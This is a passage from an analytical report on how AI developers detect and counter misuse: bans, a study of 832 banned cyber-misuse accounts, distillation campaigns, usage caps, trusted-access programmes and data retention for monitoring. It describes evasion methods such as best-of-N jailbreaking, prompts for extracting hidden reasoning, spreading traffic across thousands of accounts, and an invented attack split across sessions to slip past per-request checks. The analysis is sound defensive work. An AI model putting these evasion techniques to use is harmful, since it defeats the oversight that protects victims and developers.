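Deciding when to ban is harder, because banning one account immediately may alert the operator while their other accounts are still active, but waiting leaves the account in use. Anthropic says it tries to trace resellers' activity to an organisation and act against all of that activity together. During the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, it instead banned accounts as it identified them, over ten days while it was still working out how far the attack had spread. That seems right for an intrusion in progress, because victims could lose data with each day of delay.

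Investigators then use what they learn to write new detection rules. After studying the 832 accounts, Anthropic extended its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most common among high-risk attackers. This kind of detection improves fastest against methods investigators have already found.

Developers also notify people outside the company. In the espionage case, Anthropic informed affected organisations and worked with the authorities. A developer can notify victims only if its records identify them, and the records may not do so when an account writes malware for later use.

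Notices to other companies can be easier to act on. The dating studio used Claude for its personas, a different model to suggest replies for the real people it had hired, and another to edit profile pictures. Anthropic told the other AI developers what it had found and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had got through app-store review. It also published the network's web domains and one of its server addresses so anyone could search their own records for them.

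OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also reports actors using several models in one operation. The October 2025 report of the same title describes how investigators connected two operations with the help of findings Anthropic had published.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They included only accounts for which they had enough detail to identify the attack techniques. They matched these techniques to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that security teams use to describe attacks. In the catalogue, tactics are an attacker's goals at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection, and techniques are the ways to achieve them. The 13,873 observations covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques and sub-techniques.

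Writing malware was the most common technique, used by 560 of the 832 accounts (67%). About 65% disguised files or code, and 56% collected data from a local machine. Most accounts (84%) used at least one method of evading defences. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move between machines inside a network.

Four in five accounts in the study misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Attackers may prefer agents, but the way the researchers chose the accounts may have raised the figure. An agent session leaves a long trail of commands, so accounts that used Claude Code were probably more likely to have enough detail for the study than accounts used to ask a few questions in a chat window. Accounts that used only the chat app, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles.

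The finding that drew the most attention was that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half-year to 56% in the second. The mix of techniques also shifted toward higher risk. Looking up the accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more frequent and automated data theft 6.2% more frequent, while developing malware and other attack tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Attackers who look up a victim's accounts have usually broken in already, which suggests that Claude was helping more often with live attacks.

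Still, these changes are modest compared with the jump from 33% to 56%, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the jump. The position of the medium-risk threshold may also have contributed. Since 33% of accounts were above it in one half-year and 56% in the next, it must lie near the middle of the distribution, where a small rise in many scores can move a lot of accounts above it. The trend towards riskier use is probably real, but the jump may exaggerate it.

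#### How the risk score works

The study rates each account from 0 to 100 with what Anthropic calls the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES. It adds three parts:

score = threat profile + the model's contribution to the harm + actual or potential impact

Security analysts traditionally multiply instead, calculating risk as threat × vulnerability × impact. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack fails if any one of the three is missing. But Guru and colleagues wanted to identify accounts that deserve attention, and multiplying would give some of those accounts low scores.

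Suppose, for illustration, that each part counts for a third of the total. An attacker with clear criminal intent (90% of the maximum) gets Claude to write working malware (90%), but investigators know of no victim (0%). Adding the parts gives a score of 60, while multiplying them gives zero. Anthropic would want to find this account before there is a victim.

Guru and colleagues also consider a beginner experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally produces a self-spreading exploit. The exploit is dangerous, but multiplication again gives zero because the beginner has no harmful intent.

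The beginner would score 60, the same as the criminal, if the model's contribution and the potential impact were each rated 90%. Yet one of them should probably lose the account, while the other may only need a warning. The total helps investigators decide which case to open first, but they need the separate parts to decide what action to take. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work.

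#### Why counting techniques fails

The number of techniques an attacker used was only weakly correlated with their risk score (0.27). In a simple linear model, it would account for roughly 7% of the variation in scores.

This is partly because the most common techniques appear about equally often among high-risk and low-risk accounts. Someone who writes malware and disguises it in a dozen ways can use many of the techniques in the catalogue without touching a victim's computer. The highest-risk accounts stood out for hands-on techniques, such as logging in to remote machines, extracting stored passwords and planting hidden control pages on web servers, which were three to five times as common among them as in the whole sample.

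The catalogue also has no entry for agent-led coordination, which distinguished the November 2025 espionage campaign from others and was one reason it received the maximum score of 100.

Technical skill was an equally weak predictor. Its correlation with the score was 0.28 after the researchers removed the score's skill component to avoid correlating skill with itself. Removing that component barely changed the ranking of accounts.

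A similar problem affects their strongest predictor, movement between machines. The 54 accounts that did this averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. But the score gives extra weight to such movement, which explains some of the gap. Testing the predictor against something outside the score, such as confirmed damage to victims, would be more convincing.

### Distillation as a test of account linking

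Distillation means training one model on the output of another. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* uses the term "adversarial distillation" for systematic copying without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic call this copying a safety problem because the copy may acquire the original's abilities without its safeguards. They also have a commercial reason to stop it, so they may look harder for copying than for crimes that mainly hurt other people.

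Copying is a good test of linking because the individual requests are often ordinary coding or reasoning tasks. The evidence is in how many requests there are and what they have in common.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese developers. Its September report covered seven. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 23 million in the same months to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. It also attributed 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. The periods differ, so these totals don't give a growth rate, but copying on this scale clearly continued after the February report.

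Limits on each account would catch little of the traffic because it was spread across so many accounts. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account, which is a lot for a person but perhaps not for a busy coding agent. According to Anthropic, the phone maker Xiaomi sent over 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 per account per day.

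*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models 16,000 prompts that fitted one pattern on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. The prompts were designed to make the models reveal their hidden reasoning, which OpenAI withholds from users and which is especially useful for training a copy. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the campaign, the group of suspicious users had grown to 15,000. The earliest activity it found was from the first week of July, so the campaign lasted up to four weeks.

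Grouping requests by topic would not have helped much with some of this traffic. Xiaomi fed Claude its customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models, so the topics varied widely. Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, describes a proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests. Investigators found the form of the requests more useful. Alibaba's system, for example, added the same instruction to each request to make Claude write out its reasoning.

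Correctly linking accounts may not identify the company using them. After Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool, where some accounts also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accounts were connected because the same proxy services ran them, and Anthropic needed other evidence to determine which developer each request came from.

Outsiders can check little of that evidence. Anthropic says it has high confidence in its attributions and lists the kinds of clue it relied on. OpenAI said that people working for Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the July activity but, as Johnson points out, published no technical evidence. On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, FBI and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations against six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, according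 to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. This makes the developers' claims more credible, though the agencies may have relied partly on what the developers told them.

OpenAI now bans linked accounts in groups, an approach it set out in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. Citing that document, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that the company acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, with a sharp rise over the summer. If 1% of the links were wrong in a week with 20,000 bans, 200 people would lose their accounts because of someone else's behaviour. 日本時事新聞 notes that OpenAI gave no figure for legitimate requests it had blocked by mistake. Anthropic reported in October that its own measures against the theft of reasoning wrongly stopped fewer than 0.1% of legitimate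 requests, but that figure doesn't measure how often a ban falls on the wrong account.

### What the companies publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish case studies of misuse they have disrupted. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) contained ten, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) contained seven. Google's threat intelligence group has reported on misuse of its Gemini models since January 2025. Microsoft covers AI mainly within its wider reporting on cyber threats. Neither Google nor Microsoft appears to publish a running total of accounts banned for misusing AI.

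| Company | What it publishes | How often | Examples of counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Case studies in seven areas of harm; separate studies of cyber misuse and distillation | Threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and September 2026 | 832 banned accounts in the cyber study; 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba |
| OpenAI | Case studies, mainly of scams, influence campaigns and cyber misuse; separate posts on distillation | About every four months since June 2025 | 7 to 10 cases in some reports; thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation |
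| Google | Reports on attackers' use of Gemini and other AI | Irregularly: January and November 2025, February 2026 | More than 100,000 prompts in one distillation campaign |
| Microsoft | Reports on particular attackers; a general review of cyber threats | Review yearly; other reports as cases arise | Five state-linked groups in a joint disclosure with OpenAI in February 2024 |

These counts can't show which company has the most misuse or catches the most. A case may involve one account or thousands, and companies choose cases partly because they are new or striking. OpenAI's weekly figure covers distillation, while Anthropic's 832 accounts are a selection from a year of bans for cyber misuse.

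Google and Microsoft can see parts of an attack that a company that only provides a model cannot, because they also run email services, operating systems and security products. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of stealing data and delivering malware through hotel WiFi. Anthropic found the same method in the records of a Russian espionage group that had been using Claude, and could also describe how the group had built and maintained its tools.

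## Limiting who gets access and how much they can use

A dual-use request, such as one for an exploit, may look the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a firm hired to test its client's security. Knowing that it comes from an established testing firm gives the developer better evidence of permission than the prompt does.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer receives 10,000 identical requests for a working exploit, 9,000 from honest security workers and 1,000 from attackers. Answering them all would help attackers 1,000 times, while refusing them all would block 9,000 legitimate requests. If the developer answers only people whose identity and employer it has checked, it might answer 6,000 of the honest requests and 10 from attackers who slipped through the checks. Compared with answering everyone, this cuts harmful answers by 99% and keeps two thirds of the useful ones,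 though it refuses 3,000 honest requests. A monitor that reads only the requests could not achieve this, because the requests are identical.

One reason to restrict access is that the safeguards needed for a wider release may not exist yet. In early June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that releasing the cyber abilities of its Claude Mythos model to everyone would require safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. A week later, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 passed some cybersecurity and biology questions to an older model, and Anthropic expected this to divert some legitimate security work as well.

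Verifying a user's identity doesn't fully establish that their use is legitimate. For example, a security testing firm has permission to attack only its clients' systems, so a developer that has verified the firm still doesn't know whether a particular target agreed to the test.

### Usage caps and the price of an account

Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company caps use of its API to reduce misuse and manage capacity. Spend limits cap how much a customer can be charged in a month, while rate limits cap how fast the customer can use the API. *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* says rate limits are measured in requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. Customers on higher tiers get higher limits.

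How a customer can get past a usage limit helps show what the limit is for. Subscribers to Anthropic's Max plan can use up to half their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable models, and can then buy more. A cap that anyone can pay to exceed manages cost and capacity but does little against abuse. New API customers may start on an "Evaluation tier" with lower limits, which rise as they build up a history. Anthropic describes these starting limits as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. They slow down someone who opens an account with a stolen card and wants to use it heavily the same day, but not someone prepared to wait.

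The effect of a usage cap depends on the price of opening another account. If each account costs $5 and can send 1,000 requests a day, someone who wants to send 100,000 a day needs 100 accounts, at a total cost of $500. If the developer bans the accounts after one day, that adds half a cent to the price of each request. If they last ten days, it adds a twentieth of a cent. Halving the cap would double the total to $1,000, but it would also interrupt honest customers whose coding agents send many requests. Keeping the original cap but raising the cost of an account to $200, perhaps through an identity check, would bring the total to $20,000 without slowing existing customers.

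The copying campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 averaged roughly 670 exchanges per account in total. At the invented price of $5 an account, all 24,000 accounts would have cost $120,000, which is not much for a company that trains AI models. The resellers behind the accounts also spread traffic across Anthropic's API and several cloud platforms. In response, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

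Caps still hinder mass copying more than break-ins, because copying depends on volume. The Chinese developer MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges in the February report. An agent that logs in to a clinic's server, finds the patient database and downloads it might need 200 requests. A cap of 1,000 requests would not affect it, and a cap low enough to stop it would also stop much ordinary agent work. Caps also help investigators, because a copier who has to open thousands of accounts to get around them leaves more shared cards and addresses to find.

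### Regional blocks and identity checks

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. OpenAI's programme for security professionals is also unavailable in some regions. Such blocks deter people who don't think getting round them is worth the trouble, but work less well against organised buyers. eSecurity Planet reports that US agencies, in their September advisory, described Chinese companies reaching American models through cloud providers, services that resell several developers' models, and grey-market proxies known as "transfer stations". A request sent through a proxy may appear to come from a customer in a permitted country.

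Identity checks make replacement accounts harder to open. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks for them when people want certain capabilities and during routine account checks. The user must present a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, which Anthropic can view but does not copy.

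Anthropic's identity check rejects scans and screenshots, so a stolen picture of a passport should not be enough to pass it. But a successful check shows only that someone with a genuine document was present when the account was verified. Someone else could use the account later, and a reseller may pay people to pass the check.

### Trusted access programmes

Trusted access programmes give verified users capabilities that developers withhold from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations its restricted Mythos Preview model under Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. In June, it added about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries. Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack on their software would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could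 affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

Anthropic also runs a separate Cyber Verification Program, which anyone on a paid plan can apply to. In October, it expanded the program from one level of access to three, and Glasswing members move into the highest level. OpenAI's equivalent, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August, and Google launched its Fairwind Program in September.

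| Programme and tier | Who can join | What the developer checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business registration, the applicant's work, account security | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that flaws are real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing work, stricter security controls | Authorised attacks on systems, exploit development |
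| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review with the US government, authority to test critical systems | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, research on the most severe techniques |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, intended use, account security | Fewer refusals on some general models for defensive work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | Specialised cyber models, fewer refusals on Astra, exploit development |
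| Google: Fairwind | Governments, infrastructure operators and major technology platforms first | Security history and record of ethical conduct | A Gemini model for cybersecurity, used with an agent that finds and fixes flaws |

#### Anthropic's evidence requirements

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* favours firms with a public record. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recognised accreditation or if the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities has recently credited it with finding a flaw. A small firm with neither must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent client reference or a redacted document from its work.

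Approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. Testing firms need a second approval to use Claude for clients, even though most of their work is for clients. Anthropic also forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic) and mass destruction of data.

#### What Daybreak Blue and Red unlock

Blue and Red differ far more than their descriptions suggest. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the external checks around GPT-5.6 Sol but not the refusals trained into the model. OpenAI tested how often its models would respond to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for this work and available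 only through Red, completed 95.0%.

OpenAI chose these requests to test advanced offensive work, so the figures are weak evidence of how much Blue helps with malware analysis. They show that approval for Blue gives almost no access to the abilities that worry OpenAI most. The company has since become stricter with its strongest general model. In September, it planned to open Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and then to Blue users. By November, it still applied standard safeguards to Blue users of Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and reduced refusals only for Red.

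#### Google's partners

In July, Google announced a limited pilot for governments and trusted partners (Google DeepMind, 2026). Its Fairwind program now gives partners Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber through CodeMender, an agent that repairs code. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, partners may also do dual-use work, such as simulating attacks, if they have authorisation and a defensive or academic purpose. They may give access only to their internal security teams, and may not share or resell it.

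#### Monitoring approved users

All three companies attach conditions to use after approval. Anthropic requires participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations that already have zero data retention. OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak users, and approval does not include zero data retention. Google makes partners track their employees' access and use, and has published less about its own monitoring.

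Monitoring is harder once a developer has approved a user to write exploits, because exploit code from that user is no longer a warning sign. Monitors have to look for other evidence, such as a target with no apparent connection to the user, or an agent that sends a database to an outside server when its task was only to show that it could break in.

### Independent researchers and small defenders

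Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools, but Glasswing reached only about 200 organisations. Individuals can now apply for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, but neither company lets them apply for the tiers meant for exploit development. A researcher working alone can therefore get a much less useful tool than equally skilled testers at a large firm.

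People can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue while correcting an error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, but did not guarantee approval. OpenAI's support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

Developers mainly reply that many defenders need the results of a powerful model, not direct control of it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that a user who can receive only a patch or a security alert poses much less risk than one who can give the model instructions. Anthropic therefore uses Mythos 5 in a code-scanning service for its enterprise customers and is helping security companies build it into their products. It has also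 set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar OpenAI scheme for security vendors.

OpenAI has also committed $1 billion to help water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the programme starts in the United States, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. The credit could still substantially help a water utility that needs its security flaws found and fixed. Subsidies and patch-only tools do little for an independent researcher whose work is to direct the model at things nobody has thought to test.

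### Power over who can defend themselves

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, which called the leading developers "kingmakers" in cybersecurity. A security company without the best model may find fewer flaws than a rival that has it, so access decisions can affect which companies win customers. Restricted access also lets developers sell a capability they consider too dangerous for general release.

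Some decisions about access are political. Anthropic says it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or put them to other uses. It also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access. OpenAI, by contrast, lists defence organisations and law enforcement among its Daybreak users. The US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest tier. Its involvement adds public oversight but gives one country a say over which foreign infrastructure operators get help.

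There are reasonable answers to the charge of favouritism. Somebody has to choose who gets access, since releasing the same capabilities to everyone would give them to attackers too. Published criteria are an improvement on the handpicked list of April, and an organisation that one developer refuses can try another. The advantage of early access may also be temporary, as Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models of Mythos's class within six to twelve months. But a refused applicant still has no independent body to appeal to.

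The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details. If he is right, defenders lose less when they are refused access to Mythos, but restricting it also does less to hold attackers back. Anthropic's published results don't show whether Mythos is better. Anthropic reports that reviewers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 apparent flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated serious, and found that 90.6% were real. This is good evidence that Mythos finds real flaws, but another model might have found many of them too.

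### Approved accounts as targets for theft

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, a small group in a private Discord chat got access to Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that they got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an outside contractor, and that they then used the model regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no sign that the activity extended beyond the contractor's systems. Tech Brew (2026) noted that the group had the model before CISA did, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

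Stricter vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have prevented this, because the group got in through a supplier. The episode seems to have done no harm, but only because the people involved apparently had no interest in attacking anyone. Approved accounts are worth more to attackers than ordinary ones, because whoever takes one over gets both weaker safeguards and the owner's reputation.

Developers have responded with stricter account security. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves they are the account holder when they sign in. It accepts requests for its GPT-6 Cyber model only from internet addresses the customer has registered. Anthropic limits access keys for Defense Access to seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026 in favour of short-lived credentials. A seven-day limit would have forced the extortionists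 who used one victim's key for three weeks to steal a new key at least twice.

These measures protect against outsiders who steal a password or key, but they are much weaker against an employee with legitimate access who lends it to friends. For such cases, developers depend on limiting the number of users and monitoring what they do.

### What the programmes have published

By September, Daybreak had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (OpenAI, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026) and Fairwind had more than 650 partners (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Anthropic has given approximate membership figures for Glasswing but apparently none for the Cyber Verification Program. None of the three companies appears to have published how many people applied, how many it refused, or how many approved users it caught abusing their access.

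Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand, but doesn't say how long. OpenAI has acknowledged a verification error that caused people to lose access, but hasn't said how many were affected.

Refusal rates by type of applicant would show whether small firms and independent researchers are rejected more often than large companies. Figures on abuse by approved users would be even more useful, because the case for these programmes assumes that people who pass the checks rarely cause harm.

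## Privacy and the storage of customer data

A developer can recognise an operation spread over many sessions only if someone keeps some record of the earlier ones. But many business customers use AI models on the condition of zero data retention, a promise that the developer will not store their prompts or the model's responses after processing them. These two requirements conflicted in June 2026, when Anthropic made 30 days of storage a condition of using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 19 August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns across sessions without letting OpenAI's staff read the sessions.

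Both companies accept that a system must retain some information to detect behaviour over time. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, makes the same point in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层* (2026). The companies disagree about how much of the original text to keep, who should hold it and who may read it.

### The case for storing nothing

A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a bank's may contain figures that are not yet public. Strict rules often limit who may see such material, and firms train and clear their own staff to handle it. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, many customers, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models that required data storage. If a firm lets another company hold sensitive data, it may have to notify every client and change contracts. The Next Web's *OpenAI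 previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by an AI provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Stored data can also reach people who have nothing to do with safety, because hackers can steal it and courts can demand it. In 2025, the court hearing a copyright suit by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never stored their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, recounts the case and argues that a promise not to train on customers' data protects them less than not holding the data.

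The same article objects that neither company has disclosed what it counts as unsafe, so customers can't predict what would lead an employee to read their prompts. Some customers also worry that governments could see their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* describes safety monitoring and possible government visibility as related concepts.

Because of these objections, many companies declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5, according to DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models' reasoning, also declined to run its verified tests on the model, to avoid exposing its private questions.

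### The case for keeping a record

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of minor rewordings of a prompt in case one gets past the safeguards. It also cites espionage and data extortion campaigns, whose larger pattern is visible only across many requests.

OpenAI makes much the same argument. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, describes someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

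Customers can also benefit from a record of their requests. When a thief uses a company's stolen access key, the requests come from a trusted account, and the best clue may be that they differ from the company's usual ones. Anthropic says such thefts are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called the storage rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and could pose real risks to the business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar rule. Accepting that risk makes Anthropic's safety motive more believable, though it doesn't show how many attacks the records help to catch.

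Developers have the strongest reason to store customer data when attacks cross sessions or accounts. Within an agent session, the customer's software usually sends the conversation so far with each request, because the model needs it to choose the next step. A check on the fiftieth request can therefore cover the previous 49 steps even if the developer has stored none of them. The developer loses this context when the attacker starts a new session, or when the software shortens the history to save money.

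### Checking each request under zero data retention

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, which excludes their prompts and responses from these logs. Approved customers become responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules.

Under this arrangement, automated checks examine each request and the model's response, and may block either. OpenAI then discards the content, so there is no stored copy for anyone to decrypt. Its staff learn only the result of a check, such as the type of harm it detected, and can't read the conversation to see whether the check was right.

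Zero data retention has exceptions. To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may keep encrypted intermediate results of the model's computation on its machines for up to 24 hours. When a task runs in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. It also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for human review, because US law requires it to report such material. Some products don't qualify, including OpenAI's Agents interface, which stores data until the customer deletes it.

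Even without the content of a customer's requests, a developer can learn from how often an account triggers its classifiers. OpenAI may be able to count this, because its rules distinguish customer content from metadata such as classifier results. The count would help against a clumsy best-of-N attack in which the classifiers block hundreds of attempts before one gets through, but not against a split request whose early steps don't trigger them.

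### Anthropic's 30-day record

Anthropic's storage rule took effect on 9 June 2026. It covers the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards, on every platform that offers them. Customers who had zero data retention can keep it for older models, but they must turn storage on to use the new ones. The rule changed nothing for people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

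The real-time checks still run first. Anthropic then stores the prompt and response, and automated systems search the stored conversations for patterns across requests. For customers on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the stored conversations stay with the cloud provider. Anthropic controls the encryption by default, but eligible organisations can manage the encryption keys themselves and get a log of who has accessed their data.

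Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system has flagged it for potential harm. Anthropic logs each access and says reviewers cannot alter or suppress the log. It deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. DeepLearning.AI reports that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

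A reviewer who can read the whole exchange can dismiss a false alarm, find out what an attacker was after and perhaps identify the victim. But the customer has to trust Anthropic to judge when to look and to protect the data.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI's alternative lets software read the conversations together without letting its staff see them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two versions. In one, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In the other, which OpenAI was still developing in August, OpenAI stores the content, but the customer controls the encryption keys and OpenAI's staff have no copy of the keys.

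In both versions, each request first goes through the same individual checks as before. An automated system then examines it alongside related requests. If the system finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. Even then, its staff don't get the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it to appeal a decision or help an investigation.

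Software has to decrypt the conversations before it can search them, as DeepLearning.AI points out, so OpenAI's systems can have access to them even when its employees do not. One way to limit that access is confidential computing, which runs a program in a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read. The hardware also produces a signed fingerprint of the program, in a step called remote attestation. A customer could set its key service to release the decryption key only if the fingerprint matches a program the customer has approved.

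In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than a written policy can. He also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. Updates are difficult because developers need to change their detection rules as attackers adapt, and each change to the program produces a new fingerprint, which the customer must either check again or accept on trust.

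Appeals are difficult because OpenAI has only a label as evidence. If the label reads "cyber attack, high severity", OpenAI can suspend the account without knowing whether the alert is correct, or it can wait for the customer to investigate. Gogia says zero data retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer instead of removing it. A small software company may not have a team for this work, though a large bank might.

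### Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

After customers objected to the 30-day rule, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the stored data in their own account with Amazon, Microsoft or Google and control the encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of this data for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials. The systems send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

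Customers choose separately whether to store the data themselves, whether to manage the keys, and whether to make the review fully automated. A company could therefore keep its own records but still allow Anthropic's reviewers to examine a flagged case. Anthropic charges nothing for the service, though the customer's cloud provider charges for storing and transferring the data.

Anthropic's design resembles OpenAI's, with one possible difference. OpenAI says it receives the category and severity of each alert, whereas Anthropic's announcement describes alerts going to the customer and doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy. Alerting the customer makes sense when a key has been stolen, because the customer wants the thief caught. But if the customer is the attacker, an alert sent only to the customer warns the attacker. Anthropic's real-time checks would still apply, and the large regulated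 firms it consulted are unlikely to be fronts for criminals, though the risk grows if the service opens to many smaller companies.

### One split attack under each design

In an invented attack, a thief steals an access key from a haulage company and uses it to go after a hotel chain. The thief splits the work into five sessions:

- **Day 1:** the agent summarises published flaws in a hotel booking program.
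- **Day 3:** it writes a script that checks which servers on a list run that program.
- **Day 6:** it explains how to set up remote access to a server.
- **Day 8:** it lists the kinds of activity that common security products record.
- **Day 9:** it logs in to a hotel server and copies the guest records to an outside address.

#### Individual checks only

The first four sessions probably pass, since system administrators ask for all these things. The best chance of detection is on day 9, when a real-time check might stop the agent from copying so many records. If the thief calls the transfer a backup and the check lets it through, the developer has no record to review later. The haulage company may have no record of the conversations either, because the thief used the key without going through its software. The company might notice only an unusually high bill.

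#### A 30-day record at Anthropic

By day 6, the record includes sessions in which the thief showed interest in a flaw, searched for servers that may have it, and asked about remote access. An automated system could link these sessions then, or on day 8 when the thief asks about security products. A reviewer could then read them, suspend the key and, if the server list identifies the hotel chain, warn the chain before the thief takes any records. But the system might not recognise the pattern among a great deal of ordinary traffic.

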